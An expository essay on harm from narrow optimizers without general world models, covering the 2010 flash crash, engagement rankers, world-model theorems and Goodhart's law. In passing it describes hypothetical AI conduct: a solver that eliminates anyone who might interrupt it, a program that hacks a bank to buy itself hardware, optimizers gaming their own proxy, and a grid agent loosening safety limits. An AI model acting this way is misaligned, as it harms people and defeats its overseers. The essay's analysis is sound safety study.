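# Harm from tightly optimized systems that lack a general world model

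## What it means to optimize without a general world model

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used a computer program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to regulators' findings summarized in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the program was set to keep its orders at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Volume rose, so the program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. US share prices plunged and recovered that afternoon, in what is known as the flash crash.

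The program is one of many automated systems that optimize hard for one measurement but have no information about most of what their actions affect. Others include pricing software, the rankers that choose what people see online, and computer programs that evolve designs by trial and error. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a different kind of system, one that understands its situation and makes plans.

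An *optimizer* is a process that searches among options and keeps those that score higher on some measure, called its *objective*. The objective is often a *proxy*, which people use in place of what they want because it is easier to measure. For instance, a fixed share of trading volume can be a proxy for "no faster than the market can absorb". The regulators' report warned that this proxy is poor, since high volume does not reliably mean that willing buyers are present.

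*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or even what it should predict. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions in the mind before taking them. A survey of robotics research, *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), compares several rival definitions and finds that they share the idea of an internal representation of how the environment behaves and what actions do to it. Here, a world model means stored information that predicts what will follow from each possible action. Formally, it is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a.

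A model's scope depends on what its states describe. If s lists the positions of chess pieces, the model covers only chess. A *general world model* has states that also describe things beyond the system's own task, such as the people and institutions its actions affect. Proposals for world models can be vague about this scope. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would act as a guardrail by forecasting the effects of other systems' actions. *AI and World Models* (2026) observes that Bengio does not explicitly define the scope of its world model, which may or may not include the human social and mental world. A guardrail that modeled only physics would not help against a bad selling rule.

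A *narrow optimizer* is an optimizer with no general world model. It may predict very well within its task or make no predictions at all.

### Solving a problem and steering the world

Joar Skalse's *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* (2019) separates two meanings of the word: a system that solves a formal optimization problem, and a system that pushes its surroundings in some direction. A linear program solver is an optimizer in the first sense. It finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under a set of constraints, and can be used to work out how much of each product a factory should make to maximize profit. If its output were connected to a robot's motors, there would be no reason to expect the robot to push the world in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has produced is an optimizer in the second sense. It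 learns to push its environment steadily toward reward, but on Skalse's account it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

Skalse objected to a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which powerful problem-solving software finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating whoever might interrupt it. The ability to solve problems differs from a tendency to act on the world, and Skalse could find no argument for how the ability would turn into the tendency.

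A commenter replied that the line does not exist, because an algorithm runs only when a physical computer rearranges matter. On this view, every solver already acts on its surroundings, and confining it is an engineering job that can fail. Skalse had anticipated a similar objection by comparing two machines. One solves very large linear programs very quickly, and the other solves linear programs but also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both change the state of a computer, but they are plainly different things, and the harmless one might even be the better solver. Another reply distinguished running a program, which always changes something outside it, from optimizing the surroundings, which means systematically bringing about a certain state of them. Whether a program does the latter depends on where its feedback comes from. If the score comes from inside the computer, only states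 inside the computer can count toward it.

The objection is still useful as a warning about leaks, and the thread contains some imaginative ones, such as a program that radios a nearby router, hacks a bank account and orders itself better hardware. It matters less for the systems in question because their feedback comes from outside by design, as sales, clicks or surviving offspring. One reader proposed that the real difference is whether the optimizer has knowledge of its environment. The table learner looks like an important counterexample, because it steers its surroundings while storing nothing about them except what was rewarded.

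A stricter definition would exclude some of these systems. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possibilities and scores them against an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) agrees about bottle caps but objects that the definition also excludes things like plants, which have no explicit target yet achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. Demski suggests that learned systems of that kind might go severely wrong, though not through a planned betrayal, so a study of harm without foresight needs the wider definition.

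### Searching in the map and in the territory

John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, uses a pile of rocks to explain how a process can find good options without predicting anything. The task is to find the rock whose mass comes closest to a reference weight without going over.

One method uses a balance scale, which shows only which of two things is heavier. The searcher compares each rock in the pile with the reference weight and discards it if it is heavier. Otherwise, the searcher compares it with the best rock so far and keeps the heavier of the two. This finds the heaviest rock that doesn't outweigh the reference, without the searcher learning the mass of any rock. Wentworth calls this search in the territory.

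The other method, search in a map, is to weigh every rock first and enter the masses in a spreadsheet. The same algorithm then makes the same comparisons in the same order, but on the recorded masses instead of the rocks. At the end, someone has to find the rock in the pile that matches the winning row.

A map takes a lot of work to make, but it can serve many tasks, including ones its makers never thought of. The same spreadsheet can identify the heaviest rock or a set of rocks with a required total weight. Search in the territory avoids that work and makes fewer assumptions. If the scale drifts out of calibration between the first rock and the last, the spreadsheet will be wrong, whereas the balance only has to tip the right way. This is one reason simple feedback controllers often work well even when their designers slightly misunderstand the machinery.

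Replies to Wentworth doubted that the line is sharp. A spreadsheet is a physical object too, so in a sense all search happens in the territory, and one commenter argued that even a thermostat has a map, just one that leaves out nearly everything. A missile may fly by GPS most of the way and by its own sensors at the end. The difference seems to be one of degree, but it still matters in practice how much information a system has about options it hasn't tried. A system with no such information can reject an option only by trying it. This is harmless when the options are rocks, but when they are prices or things to show to teenagers, every trial affects people.

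### Rules, learners and selection

Three kinds of system matter for what follows, and they differ in when the searching happens.

People optimize fixed rules, such as the 2010 selling program, before running them. They choose the rule and its settings, perhaps after long testing, and it then runs unchanged. These systems are hard to classify because the people who tuned them have excellent world models, but none of that knowledge is present when the rule runs. Like the bottle cap, the rule is the product of a search and does not itself search. But it also takes readings and acts on them to hold a target, so it is an optimizer at least in Skalse's steering sense.

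Systems that learn from reward keep searching for better actions while they operate. The simplest are *model-free learners*, which record which actions led to reward without learning why.

Selection processes work on a population by producing variants, letting them succeed or fail, and copying the successes. Natural selection is the original, and engineers imitate it on computers. This is *blind search*, which finds what works by trying it, in the world or in a simulator.

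The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged animals in a similar order, which *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes and revises. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test actions internally, discard the bad options and try only the better ones. A model-free learner cannot do this internal testing because it requires a world model.

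### What "tightly optimized" adds

Plenty of narrow optimizers never hurt anyone. The word "tightly" picks out two further conditions, heavy pressure on one measure and little slack.

Optimization pressure can be roughly measured in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within the space of possible outcomes. The measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, where the fraction is 2/8 and the result is two bits. Reaching the best of a million outcomes gives about 20 bits. Demski points out that a controller takes one path through the world, so the alternatives exist only in the analyst's description, and a different description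 gives a different number.

Slack is the room between how a system normally runs and the point where it fails. The classic treatment is a model of forest fires in which a designer lays out trees and firebreaks, a spark falls, and the yield is the average density of trees left unburnt. Carlson and Doyle (1998), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, found that designs tuned for yield perform very well against the hazards they were tuned for but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. If the sparks fall elsewhere, for example, the firebreaks are in the wrong places. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, replied that maximizing yield is itself part of the problem, because it can lead to ruin. They found that a design that avoids total ruin is more robust, even when the optimization contains no errors.

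In an earlier sale, the mutual fund company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

### Hard cases

A thermostat barely meets the definition. It measures one number and acts to bring that number to a target, without any model of the house or the people in it. Its parts are much like those of the selling program. But its action shrinks the gap that triggered it, and it stops when the gap closes, so it isn't tightly optimized. The selling program's own orders, by contrast, were part of the volume it was measuring.

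A *Q-learning* table is a clear example of optimizing without a general world model. Q-learning is a model-free method that keeps a running estimate of the payoff for each action in each situation. The table predicts only this payoff, not the states that lead to it, although one could argue that predicting the payoff is enough to make it a world model. An agent with only the table could learn that a price cut pays badly without having any representation of the competitor who retaliates.

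A video ranker is a less intuitive example of a system without a general world model, because a good one predicts very well. The feed on X works on the same principle with posts. According to xAI, a model predicts the probability of each type of engagement with a post, and the score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the model works from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. Such a ranker evaluates posts before showing them, so it searches using a model of outcomes, but those outcomes are only clicks and similar engagement. The score does not include whether the viewer sleeps or what the viewer believes a year later, so the ranker is a narrow optimizer however accurate it becomes. Accurate click prediction surely requires some information about people, and mathematicians have tried to establish how much a system must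 learn in order to succeed through proofs about world models.

A chess engine is a clearer example. It has a perfect model of chess, in that it can compute exactly the position that results from any legal move. It also plans, choosing moves by what they lead to many turns later, so within chess it is on Dennett's Popperian level. But it is a narrow optimizer, because its states include nothing outside the game, such as the opponent's health or the tournament hall. It is harmless because its outputs reach only the board, while the ranker's reach people, and neither system has a model of where its outputs go.

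Natural selection also counts as an optimizer without a general world model, though it has an "objective" only in a manner of speaking. Hubinger and colleagues say that evolution selects for genetic fitness only "to a first approximation" and do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Richard Dawkins wrote that natural selection "does not plan for the future" (quoted in Today in Science History). The chapter *Evolution Within the Body* explains that selection therefore fits organisms to past environments, with no guarantee that they will suit their current one. Yet natural selection produced human brains, which do plan, and the training of a large AI model may be another case of a narrow optimizer producing something that is not narrow. The label should therefore apply to a particular process, and not automatically to what that process produces.

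The last case falls outside this category. In late July 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital incorrectly deployed new code to its order router. On August 1 some incoming orders triggered an old, defective function, which left the router unable to recognize when orders had been filled. The SEC (2013) found that in 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and that the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Like the selling program, the router traded quickly and automatically, without accounting for the effects of its trades. But with its feedback cut off it was not steering toward any measure, and no search had selected its behavior. Speed and direct access to a market can therefore ruin a firm without any optimization. The remedies also differ, because Knight could have found its fault by checking the code it deployed, and its staff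 received 97 automated emails pointing to an error before the market opened. A similar check would have found no fault in the selling program, which did what its instructions required.

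## When success requires a world model

If a system had to learn how the world works to do well at a task, narrow optimizers would be a temporary problem, because the successful ones would no longer be narrow. Researchers have proved several theorems about when success requires this learning. Whether it does depends heavily on how many different goals the system can achieve and how far into the future those goals extend.

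### Two older answers

According to a well-known slogan from cybernetics, control always requires a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the source of the slogan. Conant and Ashby studied regulators, which are devices that act on a system to keep some outcome steady. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, meaning how spread out they are. A perfect regulator produces the same outcome every time, so the entropy is zero.

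Conant and Ashby's proof considers a regulator whose actions, in one state of the system, sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. That regulator could make the outcomes less spread out by favoring whichever one is already more common. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, all but one are redundant. Without the redundant actions, the regulator is a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, which they counted as a model of the system.

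This is a very weak sense of "model", since a rule from states to actions contains no predictions. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator would qualify even if it only copied the system's state to its output or did the same thing in every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, which removes much of the need for a model. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without being useful. Alfred Harwood (2024) notes in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* that a thermostat that holds a room steadily at a uselessly hot temperature still counts as "good". Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called these regulators "unnecessarily complex".

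Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two rounds and has reason to store as little as possible. The second round determines which of many problems it has to solve. Because it can't know the problem in advance, it has to keep everything from the first round that could matter to any of them. The smallest sufficient summary is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. If only one problem were possible, the regulator could keep much less.

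Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defended the slogan in a different way in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave nearly the opposite answer. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Their many components ran in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, and had no central model to consult. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. In a later passage, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he allowed for "partial models of the world", though critics took him to reject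 representation altogether.

A system that senses the world instead of predicting it detects a consequence only after it has happened. This does little harm when an office robot bumps into a desk, but it can be expensive with a program like the one that sold futures in 2010.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must learn a world model to handle a wide range of long tasks. The paper uses "world model" in the strong sense, as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a) with limited error.

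In their simple setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A basic goal is to reach some state, or take some action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length n is the *depth* of the goal, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

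The agent's *failure rate* δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. This limit must hold for every goal up to depth n.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the agent sets prices, and we want to estimate how often a rival matches a price cut. The true probability is 0.3. The agent can meet its goal in two ways over ten price cuts: make opening move A and then see the rival match at most k of the cuts, or make opening move B and then see the rival match more than k. An optimal agent chooses the move paired with the likelier result. When k is 2, "more than two" is likelier, by 62% to 38%, so the agent opens with B. When k is 3, "at most three" is likelier, by 65% to 35%, so it opens with A. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of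 0.3 without anyone looking inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

An imperfect agent switches less predictably. With δ = 0.5, it may pick the less likely result if that result is at least half as likely as the other, so in the example the switch could come anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4. More attempts make the estimate more precise. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, and the opening move adds one, so a goal with 25 attempts has a depth of 51.

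If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105. At n = 2, even a perfect agent (δ = 0) gives a bound of only about 0.71, which is useless because always guessing 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 gives the same bound of 0.105 if its failure rate holds to depth 451.

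The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. For P = 0.01, again with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.021, twice the probability. A fairly competent agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible without contradicting the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents that have a limited horizon or sometimes fail need not learn such transitions. If the rare event is a market crash, this gap could matter more than the model's accuracy on ordinary days.

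Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents on goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced on goals of depth 200. However, they had built these agents around an explicit learned model, which they hid from the procedure. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works, but it doesn't test whether a model-free learner would acquire a model.

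The theorem covers model-free learners, because it makes no assumption about how the agent works inside. It establishes that anyone who can query the policy can compute the world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

### Agents that are optimal only for the next step

At depth 1 the theorem gives no useful limit. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, we can't infer anything from its choices about the probability of any particular transition, which could still be any value from 0 to 1.

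The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects are, so the agent's choices give no evidence about those probabilities. The point also applies to ordinary environments, because a myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If one video gets clicks 6% of the time and another 5%, the agent shows the first, just as it would if the rates were 60% and 50%.

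Myopic agents can still have models. A video ranker may choose by the immediate result and still have a detailed model of clicks. An agent could even have accurate information about what its action will lead to next year and never use it. The theorem shows only that success at immediate goals doesn't require a world model, and so isn't evidence of one.

### One objective instead of many

The main theorem also requires competence at many goals, including odd ones such as seeing a rival match at most three price cuts out of ten. Most deployed optimizers have a single fixed objective. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much the optimal policy for one reward reveals about its environment.

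An observer starts with no knowledge of the environment and treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. The number of bits gained is exactly the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. This is because swapping the effects of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties have probability zero, so learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor equal to the number of policies.

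In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a table of the best action in each state conveys about 46 bits of information, the maximum for a table of that size. A full description of the environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. An observer of the table therefore learns which action is best in each state but very little about what any action does.

The total is the same whether the reward covers an infinite future or a few steps, or even a single step if every state can be the starting point. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents, because the bits determine how the actions rank but not the individual probabilities. Also, the myopic proof relies on environments where all actions have the same effects, and these are among the ties that Harwood and colleagues could ignore.

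So a longer horizon alone does not make the policy for a single reward, such as a Q-learning table, reveal more about the world. In practice, a model may still make a good long-term policy much easier to find. The calculation covers only optimal policies without randomness or memory, in environments that the agent sees in full.

### Hidden states and changing conditions

Real systems rarely observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below 0.5. It also shows that, for deterministic agents in fully visible environments, simpler goals with only two alternative sequences each are enough, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n.

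In hidden environments, the agent must have information about the probabilities of moving between states, even if all states look identical to it. This seemingly paradoxical result holds because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Many commercial objectives, such as clicks, refer only to what the agent observes.

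Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* gives a related result for environments that return to a starting point between attempts. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. For a ranker, this would be a model of future clicks.

An earlier theorem concerns new conditions instead of new goals. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs well across a large set of distribution shifts, or changes in its conditions. Richens and colleagues showed that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a stable environment. Suppose a shop's sales and website traffic rise and fall together. An agent that can predict how both respond to its actions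 can pursue any goal involving them. It needs to know which one drives the other only if something disturbs the usual pattern.

A system that has operated only in its usual conditions may have done well without any information about cause and effect. If so, its good record is weak evidence about how it will behave when conditions change.

### Competence without a model of consequences

An agent can meet the conditions of the main theorem and still be a narrow optimizer, because "general" there means general within a given list of states. If the states describe only prices and sales, an agent that achieves every goal of depth 51 has a good model of prices and sales, but that model may not include people. The states must include whatever makes the probabilities change, or the theorem's assumptions fail, but they can omit other things that the agent's actions affect. For example, a pricing system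 may need information about what makes customers buy, but it can do its job perfectly without information about whether they can still pay the rent.

Some of a system's actions affect its own later results, as when a rival responds to a price cut. This gives an agent with long-term goals a reason to model the rival, although if it has a single objective, it may only need to learn which response serves that objective best. A myopic agent doesn't need to learn even that, because the result it is scored on comes before the rival's response.

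Systems tuned to one short-term measure therefore have the least need of a world model. They can perform their task optimally without any model of the consequences. This doesn't establish how much damage they can do, which matters for the claim that catastrophe needs foresight. Richens and colleagues propose extracting world models from capable agents so that people can check what those agents might do. The theorems also limit this safety proposal, because the procedure works better the further ahead an agent can successfully pursue its goals and recovers nothing from the choices of a purely myopic agent.

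## How pressure on a proxy becomes large-scale damage

A system with no model of the consequences of its actions does little harm as long as its proxy rises and falls with what people want. But optimizing a proxy tends to break that correlation. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

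### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the measure. If a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, the options with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tall players should still be better than average, so the problem is mild, but every inexact measure has it.

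*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the world outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For instance, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the optimizer's actions change the relationship between the proxy and the goal, as when someone builds so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind. The 2010 selling program is another case, because its orders added to the volume it was measuring.

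*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. In a story from colonial India that may be a legend, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

Only adversarial failures require understanding, and it may belong only to the people gaming the optimizer. In the cobra story, the breeders understood the bounty, but the bounty was only a rule. People who post videos can likewise learn to game a ranker that has no model of their motives. Regressional and extremal failures need only a process that favors high scorers, such as evolutionary selection. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal failures to missing or mistaken ideas about cause and effect, or "simple lack of foresight", so a better world model would prevent some of them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from this literature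 that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent.

The exception is an optimizer that deliberately manipulates its own proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excludes this case because the language models it tested were too weak to do this, but says it is entirely plausible that later systems could.

### When the loss has no limit

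Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete proxy does unlimited damage. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only J of them. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. The optimizer keeps changing the world to raise the proxy for as long as it can.

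Suppose a person has ten hours to divide between watching videos (x) and everything else (y). The person's utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. A video service optimizes the proxy ln x.

| x | y | Proxy: ln x | Utility: ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
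| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The proxy is a good guide to utility while x rises from 1 to 5. After that, utility falls at an increasing rate while the proxy rises slowly. Moving from 9.9 to 9.99 hours raises the proxy by about 0.01 and lowers utility by 2.29. The proxy can never exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, but utility has no lower limit.

A very crude process could produce this result without any information about y, by making small random changes to x and keeping those that raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss does not depend on the optimization algorithm, and that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum.

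Unlimited loss requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. This condition fails if the person's utility is x + y, because every division of the ten hours is then worth the same and the proxy does no damage. Second, some attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough to lower utility without limit. If the person always kept one hour for other things, utility could not drop below 2.20 as the proxy rose. Most real attributes have a floor, so in practice the loss stops there, but for a person's health or a firm's solvency the floor is low enough for the damage to be serious.

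One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to stop the optimizer from changing any attribute that its reward leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But there are many such attributes, and most are unknown. A narrow optimizer can't be expected to protect things it has no information about, so something outside it has to protect them.

The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a wasteful optimizer could destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee of improvement needs several assumptions:

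- The optimizer wastes nothing.
- The person knows which attributes currently matter most and puts those in the reward.
- The system leaves the person able to intervene.
- The system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

In the example, suppose x starts at 1 and rises by one hour each week. A person who checks after four weeks can stop at the best point. After eight weeks y is back to its starting value, and after nine weeks it is zero.

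Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in theory, but requires the assumptions of both.

### What stronger optimization does

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how good the top-scoring options are as selection becomes stricter. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, stricter selection keeps helping. But if the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. In that case, as selection gets stricter, the expected result improves at first and then falls back to what a random choice would give.

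That removes the benefit of optimizing but does no further harm. To show that harm can be unlimited, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to assume that extreme errors are most common among the worst options.

A high correlation between a proxy and the goal gives less protection than it may seem to. By one rule of thumb for errors with thick tails, a correlation of 0.9 justifies discarding only about the worse-scoring half of the options, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

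El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal, but the version it ranked highest scored 61,099 on the measure and only 986 on the goal. The best available version scored 56,539 on the goal. They acknowledge that this is a toy model, but it shows that choosing among fixed rules can go badly wrong even if none of the rules learns anything about the user beyond simple feedback.

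These theorems mostly assume the error is unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. Optimization remained benign with normally distributed errors, but in one example with a heavy-tailed error, it drove the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, it did so faster when extreme errors were rarer. A designer therefore can't judge a proxy just by how often it is badly wrong.

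The harm is common but far from universal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. The drop was less severe for myopic agents, which is mildly reassuring about systems that choose actions by their immediate results. The paper also derives a rule for stopping optimization early that provably avoids the drop.

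In the model of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behavior is safe, which seems to imply that simple systems are not to blame for such catastrophes. They imagine a superintelligent coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages but risks a huge blackout. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any code accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimization can do better than none, which they call "Goldilocks' law".

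But the safe behavior in this model comes from a policy that contains no information about the environment, like an untrained neural network. Narrow optimizers, such as a trading rule tuned on past markets or a design that has survived many generations of selection, contain a lot of information about what scores well. Their owners may also have given them the initial power to place orders or change what people see. So the theorem doesn't show that such systems are safe.

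*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that Goodhart's law is a reason to limit the optimization of general-purpose AI. Training never produces exactly the behavior that maximizes the objective, and the objective never captures exactly what the developer wants. Because nobody can write down the true goal, developers can't measure the error or find the point where more optimization becomes harmful. The paper therefore recommends that they stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity. A quantilizer, which is a related proposal, chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

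Their argument that the breaking point can't be found in advance applies equally to a pricing rule. Their view that serious harm is the plausible default is less well supported, because the theorems they rely on cover only particular distributions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization does not always make things worse. Maier and colleagues also predict a loss of control, but that prediction assumes that systems will protect themselves and acquire resources, which goes well beyond what a narrow optimizer does.

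### From a local error to a large harm

A bad proxy in one vending machine annoys a few customers. The same kind of error can do enormous damage in a system with more reach, more speed, more copies or tighter coupling to other systems. A firm can increase all four by signing up customers and buying faster computers, without making its software more intelligent.

*Reach* is how many people, or how much money, a system's actions affect. An engagement ranker may serve billions of users, so even a slight harm to each adds up.

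*Speed* matters relative to how fast people can respond. The 2010 program sold in minutes what the earlier sale had taken hours to sell, so people had much less time to notice the problem and stop it.

The number of identical copies matters because their errors add up, while independent errors partly cancel out. If 10,000 programs each make an independent error of about $100, some too high and some too low, the total error is typically about $10,000. If they are all copies making the same error, the total is about $1 million. Copies also remove a safeguard, since if everyone in a market follows the same selling rule, nobody is left to buy when the rule triggers.

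The term *tight coupling* comes from the work of sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow writes that small failures are inevitable in complex systems, and that tight connections occasionally let one of them cascade and bring the whole system down. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a process in a tightly coupled system must finish within a certain time once it has started. Perrow contrasted such systems with networks of separate modules, where a failure in one part need not spread.

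Perrow thought that some accidents are unavoidable and that some technologies should therefore be abandoned. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety engineering, calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about prevention. Perrow also thought that management failures caused the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that complexity and coupling only made them worse. Coupling plays the same role here, enlarging an error that already exists.

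### Loop gain

Feedback can also enlarge an error. In a liquidation cascade, for example, falling prices force some investors to sell, which pushes prices down further and forces more sales. The *loop gain*, g, is the fraction of a change that comes back after one trip round the loop. A shock of size 1 comes back as g, then as g², and so on, so the total effect is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1−g).

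A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the original shock, and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Small changes in the gain matter much more near 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2, but going from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 10 to 20. At 1 or above, the effect keeps growing until something stops it, such as a trading halt or a lack of money.

Speed makes this worse. Suppose the loop gain is 1.1 and people need an hour to step in. By then, the accumulated effect is about 16 times the original shock if each trip round the loop takes six minutes, and about 3,000 times if each trip takes one minute.

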